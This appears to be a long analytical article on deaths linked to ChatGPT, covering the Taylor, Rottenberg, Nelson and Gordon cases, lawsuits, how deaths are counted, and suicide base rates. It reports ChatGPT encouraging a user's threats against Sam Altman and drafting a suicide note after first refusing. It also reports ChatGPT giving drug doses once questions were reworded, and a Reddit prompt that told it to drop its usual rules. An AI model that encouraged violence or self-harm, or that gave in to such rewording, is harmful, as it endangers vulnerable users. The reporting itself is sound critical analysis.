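Of the nine people, only Alex Taylor and Sophie Rottenberg, who is probably the ninth in the count, had no lawsuit filed against OpenAI over their deaths or their conversations by January 2026. Neither family appears to have sued since. Taylor's father has criticized the police at least as sharply as any AI company. The public knows about both deaths mainly because a parent of each spoke publicly and reporters read some of the chats.

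### Alex Taylor

Taylor had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and lived with his father, Kent, in Port St. Lucie, Florida. After the first *New York Times* report, *Rolling Stone* examined his transcripts. Al-Sibai summarized both outlets' findings in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*.

He had used ChatGPT without trouble until early 2025, when he began writing a dystopian novel with its help. He gave up the novel and set out to build a "moral" AI with something like a human soul. He fed Eastern Orthodox texts to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. He also studied jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's restrictions.

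ChatGPT began to answer as a character called Juliet, and Taylor came to think of Juliet as his lover. Less than two weeks later, Juliet described being murdered by OpenAI. WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter* quotes the message as his father remembered it: "They are killing me, it hurts." His father said Juliet also asked for revenge. A likely explanation is that ChatGPT was continuing a story. Taylor had been writing science fiction with it, and a conscious machine destroyed by its makers is a stock plot of the genre. But Taylor believed the murder was real, and his father had never seen anyone mourn so hard.

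Taylor searched ChatGPT for traces of Juliet and asked it for pictures, and it produced images of a murdered woman. He decided OpenAI was taunting him and wrote that he wanted to kill Sam Altman. "You should want blood," ChatGPT replied. "You're not wrong." Taylor was threatening a named person, which Stein-Erik Soelberg did not do in his public chats. OpenAI later said it might refer messages of this kind to the police. None of the coverage mentions anyone at OpenAI seeing Taylor's threat.

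OpenAI could fairly point out that he had worked to remove the safeguards, and his father acknowledged to WPTV that his son "was able to defeat some of those guardrails". But developers should expect delusional users to attempt jailbreaks, because a man who thinks a company has trapped or killed someone he loves has every reason to try.

Taylor had also stopped taking his psychiatric medication without telling his father. The published accounts do not give the date he stopped. If it was before Juliet appeared, a relapse could explain much of what followed, including the attachment, but if it was afterwards, the attachment may have contributed to the relapse.

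It is also uncertain how much of this happened in ChatGPT. Kent Taylor recalled telling his son on 25 April that "Claude AI is just an echo chamber". He may have confused Claude with ChatGPT, or they may have been arguing about something Claude had written. The transcripts, and his son's belief that OpenAI had killed Juliet, are good evidence that ChatGPT was involved. Nobody has published his son's conversations with the other two chatbots.

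### The police shooting

Taylor punched his father over the remark about the echo chamber, and his father called 911. According to the website Suggest, Taylor then picked up a knife and said he would get the police to kill him, and his father called again to warn them. Taylor waited outside and wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. It answered with crisis counselling resources.

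That is the only crisis message in the coverage, and it came when officers were already on their way. Reporters have quoted only a small part of the transcripts, so there may have been earlier ones. In the published passages, ChatGPT recognized the danger when he said plainly that he was about to die, but it had gone along with his grief, delusions and threats for days. Al-Sibai concludes from the transcripts that dying this way had been his plan "all along", but the message quoted in support was sent while the police were on their way, so it can show only what he intended by then.

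NBC Miami's *35-year-old man with knife fatally shot by officers in Port St. Lucie* gives the police account. Two officers answering a domestic violence call walked round a corner and met a man running at them with a knife. They fired when he ignored commands to drop it. Police released thirty seconds of body camera video, and WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer involved shooting* reported that it shows him charging. Police chief Leo Niemczyk called the shooting justified and said the officers had no time to plan a nonlethal response.

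Kent Taylor objects that the department sent no crisis intervention team and did not try to calm his son. His criticism is mostly about whom the police sent and how they approached the house, while Niemczyk, the chief, defends what the officers did once the son ran at them. Niemczyk said there had been statements about "suicide by cop" as the officers were arriving, so some warning had reached the police. The 911 recordings would show how much the police knew and when, but they had not been released two months later.

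The Florida Department of Law Enforcement took over the investigation. Neither its findings nor any decision by prosecutors about the officers appears to be public, so "justified" is the chief's judgment of his own department.

### Sophie Rottenberg

In her *New York Times* essay, Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, wrote that the chatbot often gave her daughter sensible advice, but complained that it could not tell anyone how ill Rottenberg was.

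Rottenberg had worked as a health policy analyst in Washington. In 2024 she quit her job and climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she was looking for work, sleeping badly and feeling anxious. Around October she created Harry by giving ChatGPT instructions she had found on Reddit. According to The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), the instructions were for it to act as the best therapist in the world, free of the usual rules for AI, and not to refer her to outside professionals.

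In the log, ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's mention of suicidal thoughts with a six-step plan. In the part that NPR published, it told her to talk to a therapist, consider seeing a psychiatrist, write down the numbers of people she trusted, and call 988. At least in that exchange, ChatGPT did not obey the instruction against referrals, although Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final* reported that it appeared to have done so.

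Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, read the log for NPR. She found that ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests, such as one for a morning routine, but not necessarily to the state she was in. Whiteside would have begun by asking when the suicidal thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Whiteside knew that Rottenberg had died, which makes missed chances easier to spot, but these are basic questions to ask a suicidal person.

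In early November, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley recalls similar messages in which her daughter listed a loving family, good friends and financial security before stating the same plan. ChatGPT did not ask what felt so wrong despite these things.

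### What her parents could not see

*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," Reiley wrote in her essay, but AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". She argues that confiding in ChatGPT relieved the pressure to confide in people. She told NPR that without it, more would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships, "and she might be alive today". She was more cautious with Scripps News, saying that nobody can know whether her daughter would have told a person instead.

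One episode supports this argument somewhat more firmly. In early 2025 Rottenberg was living with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and they asked her to list the things she would do for herself each day. She gave them a thoughtful list, which they took as a sign that her mind was clearing, but ChatGPT had written it. She could have copied such a list from a magazine, but her parents might have recognized that more easily.

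Some accounts exaggerate how completely she hid her illness. Scripps News wrote that nobody knew she was considering suicide, but her parents knew of one crisis. Reiley told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, that her daughter phoned from West Virginia on 14 December 2024, seven weeks before she died on 4 February, and said she had thought of taking her life. Her parents drove there at once and brought her home. She persuaded them that it had been a passing moment, and they did not know that the thoughts had continued. Since she reassured them in person, she might have kept a good deal from them even without a chatbot.

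ChatGPT also helped with the note she left, after refusing her first two requests. According to The Times, she gave it her own thoughts and asked for a version that would hurt her family less. Her parents hated the result, which did not sound like her. ChatGPT's help with the note cannot explain why she became suicidal, but a request for such help is one of the clearest signs of danger. ChatGPT had evidently treated it as a sign of danger when it refused twice, so its later agreement is hard to excuse as a failure to recognize the risk.

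### Whether a chatbot should alert someone

Reiley argues that a human therapist who heard that a client had chosen a date to die would have had to urge hospital treatment or contact the authorities. She told Hepburn that this duty is ethical and "in many cases" legal. ChatGPT had no such duty, and at the time her daughter was using it, it could not contact anyone.

The main difficulty with this argument also appears in her essay. In a passage Tangermann quotes, Reiley suggests that her daughter may have held back from her therapist because she feared what the therapist would have to do if told, whereas talking to a robot "had fewer consequences". If so, her daughter might have told ChatGPT just as little had it been able to raise the alarm. Reiley accepts that privacy is the main obstacle and says she does not know the answer.

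Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specializes in suicide, replied to the essay in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). Freedenthal, who once hid suicidal thoughts from everyone, thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for Rottenberg's secrecy. Freedenthal also predicts that "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it" if ChatGPT starts notifying others. That could be a serious loss for people who cannot talk to anyone else, provided the chatbot's replies are sound.

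Freedenthal cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before. In another study, 48 per cent of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. These figures make it more likely that Rottenberg would have kept her secret anyway, but they do not measure how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert others. How much those people would lose also depends on how much confiding helps, and months of it did not lead Rottenberg to tell her therapist.

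Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) raises practical objections to reporting users to the authorities. Wary users would move to other chatbots, some of them abroad and beyond the reach of US police. Useless reports would overwhelm the authorities, and some police visits would harm innocent people. The article is about crime, but the objections apply at least as well to suicide, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Taylor's death shows that a police visit can be dangerous even when the caller is a father who knows his son is ill.

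Those practical objections are much weaker against an alert to a friend or relative. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced such an alert, called Trusted Contact, which it had announced in February. The user names a contact, who has to agree. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team at OpenAI then reviews the exchange. If the team sees a serious risk, the contact gets a short message advising them to check in, with no details of the chat.

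Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR this was "a small step in the right direction." A user can open a second account without a contact, and may become more distressed if a friend ignores the invitation. OpenAI says adoption has been good but gave NPR no numbers.

Rottenberg would probably not have named anyone that autumn, because she had instructed Harry above all to keep what she said private. She might well have named someone a few months earlier, when she was asking ChatGPT for a Kilimanjaro training plan and had less to hide. The feature is therefore likely to work best if OpenAI offers it to everyone long before any sign of trouble.

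Wilcox would prefer a trained 988 counsellor to join the conversation. This would require many counsellors, but users wouldn't have to fear their family finding out, and they would have someone who knows what to ask.

### What a lawsuit could add

Neither parent has damages from OpenAI at stake, and both have volunteered facts that help the company. Reiley says ChatGPT recommended professional help and she does not blame it for the death. Kent Taylor says his son got past the guardrails, AI is still useful, and he used it to write the obituary because he could not bear to write it himself. The lawyers who announced Zane Shamblin's case, however, did not mention the crisis line. The parents can still have other motives. Reiley is campaigning for regulation, and any grieving parent may look for an explanation that makes the death less senseless.

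Reporters also had unusually good access to Rottenberg's conversations. Her family gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages and let an outside psychologist read the log, whereas the public has seen only excerpts of Adam Raine's. But nobody has had a strong reason to search Rottenberg's log for passages that favour OpenAI. The company searched Raine's conversations for such passages. It has responded to Rottenberg's death with condolences and a general description of its safeguards.

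No one has questioned either parent under oath. A lawyer for OpenAI would surely have asked Kent Taylor why he named Claude, and Reiley what the family and the therapist knew after the call from West Virginia. A court could also obtain medical records, which would show when Kent Taylor's son stopped his medication and how doctors assessed the hormonal problems that Rottenberg had alongside her depression.

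Rottenberg's messages had no dates when her family found them. Her mother can see her getting worse from page to page, but can't tell exactly how long before Rottenberg's death ChatGPT agreed to write the note. OpenAI's records might show this, but without a lawsuit the family has no obvious way to make the company produce them.

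## Deaths the count left out and deaths reported since

By 20 January 2026, reporters, lawyers or officials had linked ChatGPT with the deaths of at least four people outside the nine. One was Sam Nelson, whose mother, like Sophie Rottenberg's, read her child's conversations with ChatGPT after his death and at first did not sue. The others were Austin Gordon, whose mother had just sued OpenAI; Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who died in the Las Vegas bombing; and a woman whose husband killed her in Maine. Whether they belong in the total depends on how strong a link the person counting requires.

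### Sam Nelson

Nelson was 19 and studied psychology at the University of California, Merced. He died of an overdose at home in San Jose on 31 May 2025. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) made his death public in early January 2026. It draws on 18 months of chat logs supplied by his mother, Leila Turner-Scott.

He first asked ChatGPT about a drug in November 2023, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. It refused to answer and told him to see a health professional. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the page. Over the following months, ChatGPT began to answer his questions about drugs. It suggested amounts, recommended music to go with a drug and told him "You're doing this right" when he planned to take more the next time.

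Nelson often got these answers by presenting a question as theoretical or ordering ChatGPT not to dodge it. Sometimes rewording the question was enough. In February 2025, ChatGPT told him that a combination was unsafe, then gave him specific advice after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". Amaurie Lacey had allegedly got past a refusal with one harmless explanation.

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that he had taken a huge overdose. ChatGPT replied that his life was in danger and urged him to get help. Over about ten hours of further questions from the account, its answers became steadily more relaxed. Nelson asked about a worrying symptom but said he did not want to hear about the dangers, because "I don't want to worry". ChatGPT correctly named the likely cause but said the symptom was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist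 at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that it could have been a sign of Nelson's nervous system shutting down, and that he would have told Nelson his worry was justified.

On 30 May Nelson and his mother went to a clinic, where he got a number to call to make an appointment with a psychiatrist. Shortly after midnight he asked ChatGPT whether one drug would relieve the nausea that another had given him. It warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take the second drug only if he had not had alcohol or anything similar. Then it suggested an amount and offered more help if the nausea lasted. According to the toxicology report, the two drugs and alcohol together killed him, probably by suppressing his breathing.

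His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* says ChatGPT allegedly prescribed the combination "without warning of risk", but the passages SFGATE published include a warning. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT told him to take a "lethal mix" of the two drugs, but the mixture that killed him also contained alcohol, which ChatGPT had told him to avoid.

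OpenAI will probably rely on that warning. But ChatGPT then gave an amount, which a nauseous 19-year-old could easily take as permission. Smolin would never have recommended the second drug, and he faulted AI for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. One obvious question was whether Nelson had been drinking.

Turner-Scott accepts that her son chose to take drugs, but she believes ChatGPT contributed heavily to his death by encouraging him and making him feel safer than he was. The logs give her claim some support, because he kept asking how to avoid the kind of overdose that killed him. Ars Technica reports that, according to the complaint, he told her ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. But he ignored some of its warnings, and he might have taken the same drugs on a stranger's advice or without any advice. The toxicology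 report cannot show whether ChatGPT's last answer changed what he took.

OpenAI's own tests suggest he trusted it too much. The version he used, released in 2024, scored 32 per cent on "realistic" health conversations and zero on "hard" ones. Those scores cover health advice in general, so they are only a rough guide to how the model handled questions about drugs. OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation" and did not answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record.

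### Austin Gordon

Gordon was 40 and lived in Colorado. Police found his body at a hotel on 2 November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles on 12 January 2026, eight days before DogeDesigner's post. The Superior Court of California (2026) later joined her case to the Raines'. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* mistakenly calls him Austin Gray, so anyone tallying deaths from news reports could count him twice.

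*Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on Gray's 59-page complaint and an interview with Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones. Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and jokes to share with Jones. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it he loved it, to see what it would do, and it answered, "I appreciate you too." When he told it again in 2025, it answered, "I love you too."

Zane Shamblin's log also covers an older and a newer model, but Gordon came closer to running an experiment because he sent both models the same message. However, by 2025 ChatGPT had a long history with Gordon to draw on, and the two were already using nicknames by late 2024. The warmer reply could have come from the new model, that history or both.

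After he broke up with Jones in 2025, he told ChatGPT that he wanted her back. It advised against this for now and told him he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do". He was in therapy and taking medication. Jones remembers him leaving his phone face down when they were together, so the people close to him may not have realized how much he relied on ChatGPT.

Gray alleges that in October ChatGPT turned *Goodnight Moon*, the picture book he had loved as a child, into what her lawyers call a "suicide lullaby". CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes her claim that it described the end of existence as peaceful and told him he should not be afraid. According to the complaint, he had told ChatGPT he did not want to die. If the quotations are fair, they are among the clearest examples of encouragement in any of these cases.

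Police found a copy of the book beside his body. It connects his last conversations with ChatGPT to his death, whereas in most of the lawsuits the evidence of ChatGPT's influence comes almost entirely from the chat logs. The book is not conclusive evidence, though, because it had mattered to him long before ChatGPT discussed it.

Gordon also knew about Adam Raine. Courthouse News reports that Gray said her son worried ChatGPT was manipulating him, while Cole writes that he seemed to think he couldn't be manipulated. He may have felt both at different times. Gray is asking the court to order prominent warnings about psychological risk, but a warning would have told him little he did not already know. She is also asking for ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide and notify an emergency contact, which would have been more likely to help him.

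The date of Gordon's death matters to the case against OpenAI because the company can hardly argue that it was unaware of the general danger by then. All nine people in the count had died by the end of August 2025. Gordon died more than two months after OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and less than three weeks after Altman wrote that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in August but still offered GPT-4o, the model Gray blames. The company told CBS News that Gordon's death was a "very tragic situation" and that it was reviewing the filings.

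### How the rule for inclusion changes the total

Gordon would appear in almost any count, because his mother has sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Nelson's case is harder to classify. ChatGPT encouraged him to use drugs and gave him information about them, but nobody alleges that it encouraged him to die.

In Livelsberger's case, the police said only that he had used ChatGPT to search for information. The link to ChatGPT is even weaker for the woman in Maine, because none of its published replies connect her husband's heavy use with his delusion about her.

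The table applies four rules to the thirteen deaths that were public by 20 January.

| Rule for inclusion | Deaths | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has sued OpenAI over the death | 8 | Rottenberg, Taylor, Nelson, Livelsberger, the woman in Maine |
| ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide, a delusion or dangerous behaviour | 9 | Lacey, Rottenberg, Livelsberger, the woman in Maine |
| ChatGPT allegedly gave encouragement, information or practical help | 12 | The woman in Maine |
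| Reports or testimony mention ChatGPT use, whatever it replied | 13 | Nobody |

Some of these placements are debatable. Lacey's lawyers could argue that ChatGPT's friendly tone encouraged him, and Rottenberg is in the third row only because ChatGPT helped with her note. With the placements as they stand, the encouragement rule also gives nine deaths, but it counts Gordon and Nelson instead of Lacey and Rottenberg, so two people who both report nine deaths may mean different people.

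Publishers of AI incident databases face the same choice. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news reports, with a notice that the results are not its official views. Its *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT tried to discourage Nelson, but treats his death "following these interactions" as proof that ChatGPT's output caused it. Similar reasoning could apply to any death that came soon after a conversation about the same subject.

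OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) is similarly firm, stating that a ChatGPT update led to "three confirmed deaths". By contrast, the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387*, on Gordon's death, begins "Lawsuit Alleged".

Counting database entries would not give the number of deaths either. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) groups Nelson's overdose, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida in a single entry.

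### Deaths reported since January 2026

At least twenty-two more deaths have joined the public record since then. Some happened in 2025 but drew lawsuits or wide attention only later.

| When | Who died | Kind of death | Reported connection with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Two men at Florida State University | Shooting | Gunman sought advice before the attack |
| June 2025 | American woman, 29 | Suicide | Came to believe she was a prophet |
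| 2025 | Alice Carrier, 24, from Canada | Suicide | Alleged encouragement |
| January and February 2026 | Two men in Seoul | Poisoning, with a woman charged | Suspect asked for information, police say |
| February 2026 | Bowen Wan, 31, in Seattle | Epileptic seizure | Plan for reducing her medication |
| February 2026 | Eight people at Tumbler Ridge | Shooting | OpenAI had closed the killer's account |
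| March 2026 | Two women, 18 and 20, in Surat, India | Suicide | Searched for information, police say |
| April 2026 | Mathias Habib, 15, from Lebanon | Suicide | Long discussions of death and nihilism, parents allege |
| April 2026 (arrest) | Two doctoral students in Florida | Killing, with a man charged | Suspect asked relevant questions, prosecutors say |
| August 2026 | Mother and son in Massachusetts | Killing, with a teenager charged | Requests for stories about killing his family |

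Sixteen of these twenty-two deaths were killings by other people, compared with only two of the thirteen deaths public by January (Suzanne Adams's and the one in Maine). Two mass shootings account for much of the change, and detectives may also be searching suspects' chat histories more often. Musk's advice not to let loved ones use ChatGPT would not have protected most of these sixteen people, because the danger to them came from someone else's use.

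The new suicide cases resemble the earlier ones. Alice Carrier's mother sued on 11 June 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Carrier told GPT-4o that she had attempted suicide and did not want to call a crisis line. GPT-4o agreed with her and wrote that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous". Some callers have bad experiences, and a counsellor might acknowledge that before suggesting another person to talk to. The lawyers allege that GPT-4o repeatedly invited her to keep talking to it, and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service.

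Habib was younger than any of the nine when he died on 22 April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced his family's suit in October. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so any conversations he had with ChatGPT in his last weeks were with a newer model. If his parents can show that those conversations contributed to his death, OpenAI cannot claim that retiring GPT-4o fixed the problem.

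Bowen Wan's death involved epilepsy medication rather than suicide or delusions. She felt that the medication was slowing her thinking and asked ChatGPT about taking less. Her chat logs show that it encouraged her and drew up a plan lasting several weeks. By the end of the plan, she had stopped taking the medication. Her parents sued in October 2026. The link between ChatGPT's advice and her death is easier to trace than in the suicides, because stopping epilepsy medication is a well-known cause of seizures. The link isn't certain, though, because people who take their full dose sometimes have fatal seizures too.

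The suits over the Florida State shooting also concern information. In May 2026, the widow of one of the two men killed filed suit. In July a survivor, Madison Askins, filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleging that ChatGPT had assisted and encouraged the attack. It opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder". This is a prosecutor's opinion, and no court has made such a finding.

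On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and then five pupils and a teacher at the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had shut down her account eight months earlier because of disturbing conversations. Dupré recounts that the company considered telling the police but decided against it, and that she opened a new account. Stein-Erik Soelberg's public chats contained no threat for OpenAI to report, but in this case OpenAI had identified the danger and had to decide what to do about it. The claim that it should have called the police could succeed even if all of ChatGPT's replies had been faultless.

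With the thirteen known in January, these deaths bring the total to at least thirty-five under the broadest rule. Fifteen people took their own lives, if Taylor is included. Two died after asking for advice about drugs or medication, and the remaining eighteen were killed by other people.

### Lawsuits and deaths are different counts

Dupré counted more than 50 lawsuits in September 2026, but they cover psychological harm and injury as well as death, so the total is not a death count. Thirty-seven concerned the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died. The victims' families had filed seven of these in April. The other thirty were new, and Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that people who were present at the shooting, including students, had filed them. All thirty plaintiffs had survived, so their suits more than doubled the total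 in one week without adding any deaths.

Thirteen complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, listed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), are an even clearer example. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and cite suicide and violence among the harms. Of the five private suits, only the one for Habib is over a death. Two others concern the mental health of living plaintiffs, and a proposed class action is about children's data. In the fifth, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

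Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines and Adams's estate, puts wrongful death and personal injury claims in one category. That makes sense for a firm that handles both, but someone counting deaths would separate them.

A count of lawsuits can also be too low. Rottenberg's and Taylor's families have not sued, and the deaths in Surat are known from the police. The count may also be months behind. Turner-Scott told SFGATE in January that she did not have the energy to sue, and such a count would not have included her son until May, almost a year after he died.

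### The latest tally of deaths

The newest running total appears to be LLMDeathCount.com's March 2026 figure of 23 deaths, 16 of them attributed to ChatGPT. The article *LLM death toll hits 23 after man dies* describes the site as counting deaths "caused by conversations with AI chatbots", but the article's figures for each company add up to only 21.

The site seems to apply that rule loosely. The oldest victim it lists was 83, the same age as Adams, who never used ChatGPT. It also lists a 19-year-old student who died in December 2025 after joining a TikTok trend in which people send a chatbot a set phrase and get back a harsh account of their faults. The article does not identify the chatbot or explain how anyone established that its reply caused the death.

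The article also describes the student's death as the third most recent on the list, so only two of the listed deaths were later. Those could be the two men poisoned in Seoul in January and February, but they can't include all eight people shot at Tumbler Ridge on 10 February. The site's makers may have decided that the shooting did not qualify, or they may not have added it yet. Including its victims would have raised ChatGPT's total from 16 to 24.

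## What usage figures and studies show about cause

Even a complete list of deaths cannot show whether ChatGPT makes death more likely. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of users who are alive, including any whose suicide ChatGPT helped prevent, and it cannot show how many of the dead would have died anyway. Answering these questions requires figures for users as a whole, and studies that compare groups of people or test how chatbots reply.

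### Users who show signs of a crisis

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post dated 27 October. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.07 per cent, including some of the same people, show possible signs of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, or mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that Altman had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the two percentages would represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

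| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because one person may show several of these signs.

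The last column uses the total of more than 900 million weekly users from OpenAI's February 2026 update, which contained no new percentages. In August 2026, NPR still used the October 2025 rate to estimate that over 1.35 million people a week expressed suicidal plans or intent. The increase from 1.2 million therefore reflects a larger user base and does not show whether the average user was in more or less distress. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

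To get the percentages, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to recognising worrying conversations, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a system that flags conversations. Because these conversations are so rare, small errors can greatly distort the percentages. If the system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no suicidal intent, there would be about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledged that it tolerates some false positives to catch more of the real cases, but it did not give the error rates in the post. The system must also miss people, because the 0.15 per cent covers only explicit signs, and someone who hides the purpose of a question, as Amaurie Lacey allegedly did, may not give any.

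The percentages are also for a single week. The total for a year is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and more than 60 million, if they were different people each week.

None of this is direct evidence about cause, because people may tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts they had long before they opened it, as Joshua Enneking did.

### How many suicides to expect anyway

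Altman's remark to Musk about the number of ChatGPT users hinted at an argument from the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a population anyway, before anyone considers a suspected cause. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, a figure that also appears in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The number to expect among ChatGPT's users, if ChatGPT had no effect at all, is:

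expected suicides = users × yearly rate × years

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 × 1 = 72,000

That is about 200 people a day. The nine deaths all happened between February and August 2025. ChatGPT was growing quickly then, but if it averaged 500 million weekly users over those seven months, the same formula gives about 26,000 suicides.

These numbers are rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Small children, who almost never die by suicide, are a much larger share of the world's population than of ChatGPT's users, so the true rate among users could be higher. Users may also be better off or healthier than average, which could make it lower. Even half the rate would mean 36,000 suicides a year among users.

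Seven or eight suicides among users are therefore no evidence, taken as a bare number, that ChatGPT raises the risk.

The same arithmetic shows that a flagged conversation is a weak predictor of suicide. If 72,000 users a year die by suicide, about 1,400 die in an average week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs of intent that week, they would be only about one in 900 of the 1.2 million people OpenAI's figure covers. Most of the alerts that any system sends to relatives or the police will therefore be about people who would have survived the week, though they may still need help.

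### What the base rate leaves open

The calculation does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. A large hospital expects many patients to die of their illnesses every year, but it can still be responsible for the death of one to whom a nurse gave the wrong drug, and checking that would require looking at the patient's chart. Similarly, the number of other users who died that year does not make it less troubling that ChatGPT told Adam Raine not to leave evidence of his plans for his family to find.

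The calculation also does not show that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide across all its users, because it assumes this from the start. If ChatGPT raised or lowered users' risk by a tenth, it would cause or prevent about 7,200 deaths a year. Either effect would change the worldwide number of suicides by only one per cent, which normal variation from year to year could easily hide. The public list of linked deaths might also look much the same in both cases, because the news rarely covers people who decide against suicide after a conversation with ChatGPT.

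To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it, and such people are hard to identify. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, cites survey data suggesting that heavier chatbot use may go with worse mental health, but this may be because lonely and depressed people turn to chatbots more often. Researchers who ignored this possibility could wrongly attribute earlier distress to ChatGPT, just as a simple comparison of people who do and don't see therapists could make therapy look harmful.

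Randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT or not would solve that problem, but suicide is rare. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, researchers would need to follow about 37 million people for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase. They would need fewer people if they measured something more common, such as suicide attempts or emergency visits. They could also compare the chat histories of people who died by suicide with those of people of the same age and psychiatric history who did not. OpenAI could contribute more than anyone because it knows which model each user was talking to and when it replaced that model with another, although it does not automatically know which users have died.

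### Why the known cases are an undercount

A death is publicly linked to ChatGPT only if someone finds the conversations, understands what they are, and tells a lawyer, a reporter or the police. Chance plays a large part, as the discovery of Sophie Rottenberg's chats showed. Some users, like Lacey, delete most of their chats. Other families will be unable to unlock the phone, or will find the messages and keep them private.

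Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when disturbing conversations began to spread, the company's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. So for at least part of the time in which the nine people died, OpenAI itself would have had no good count of such cases.

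Where the nine people lived is another sign that the count is missing many cases. All of them lived in the United States, yet most of ChatGPT's 800 million users would live elsewhere even if every American used it every week. It is much more likely that American lawyers and newspapers were looking for such cases, and that families elsewhere had nobody to take their cases to, than that ChatGPT is more dangerous to Americans. The deaths in Canada, India, South Korea and Lebanon that became public later fit that explanation.

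The size of the undercount depends on what "linked" means. If one in a hundred of the 72,000 users expected to die by suicide each year had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, there would be 720 such deaths a year, many times the number anyone has listed. One in a hundred is a guess, and probably a low one. Most of those 720 people might have died whatever ChatGPT had replied, though. The public record surely omits many deaths in which the person confided in ChatGPT, but that doesn't show how many of those people would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

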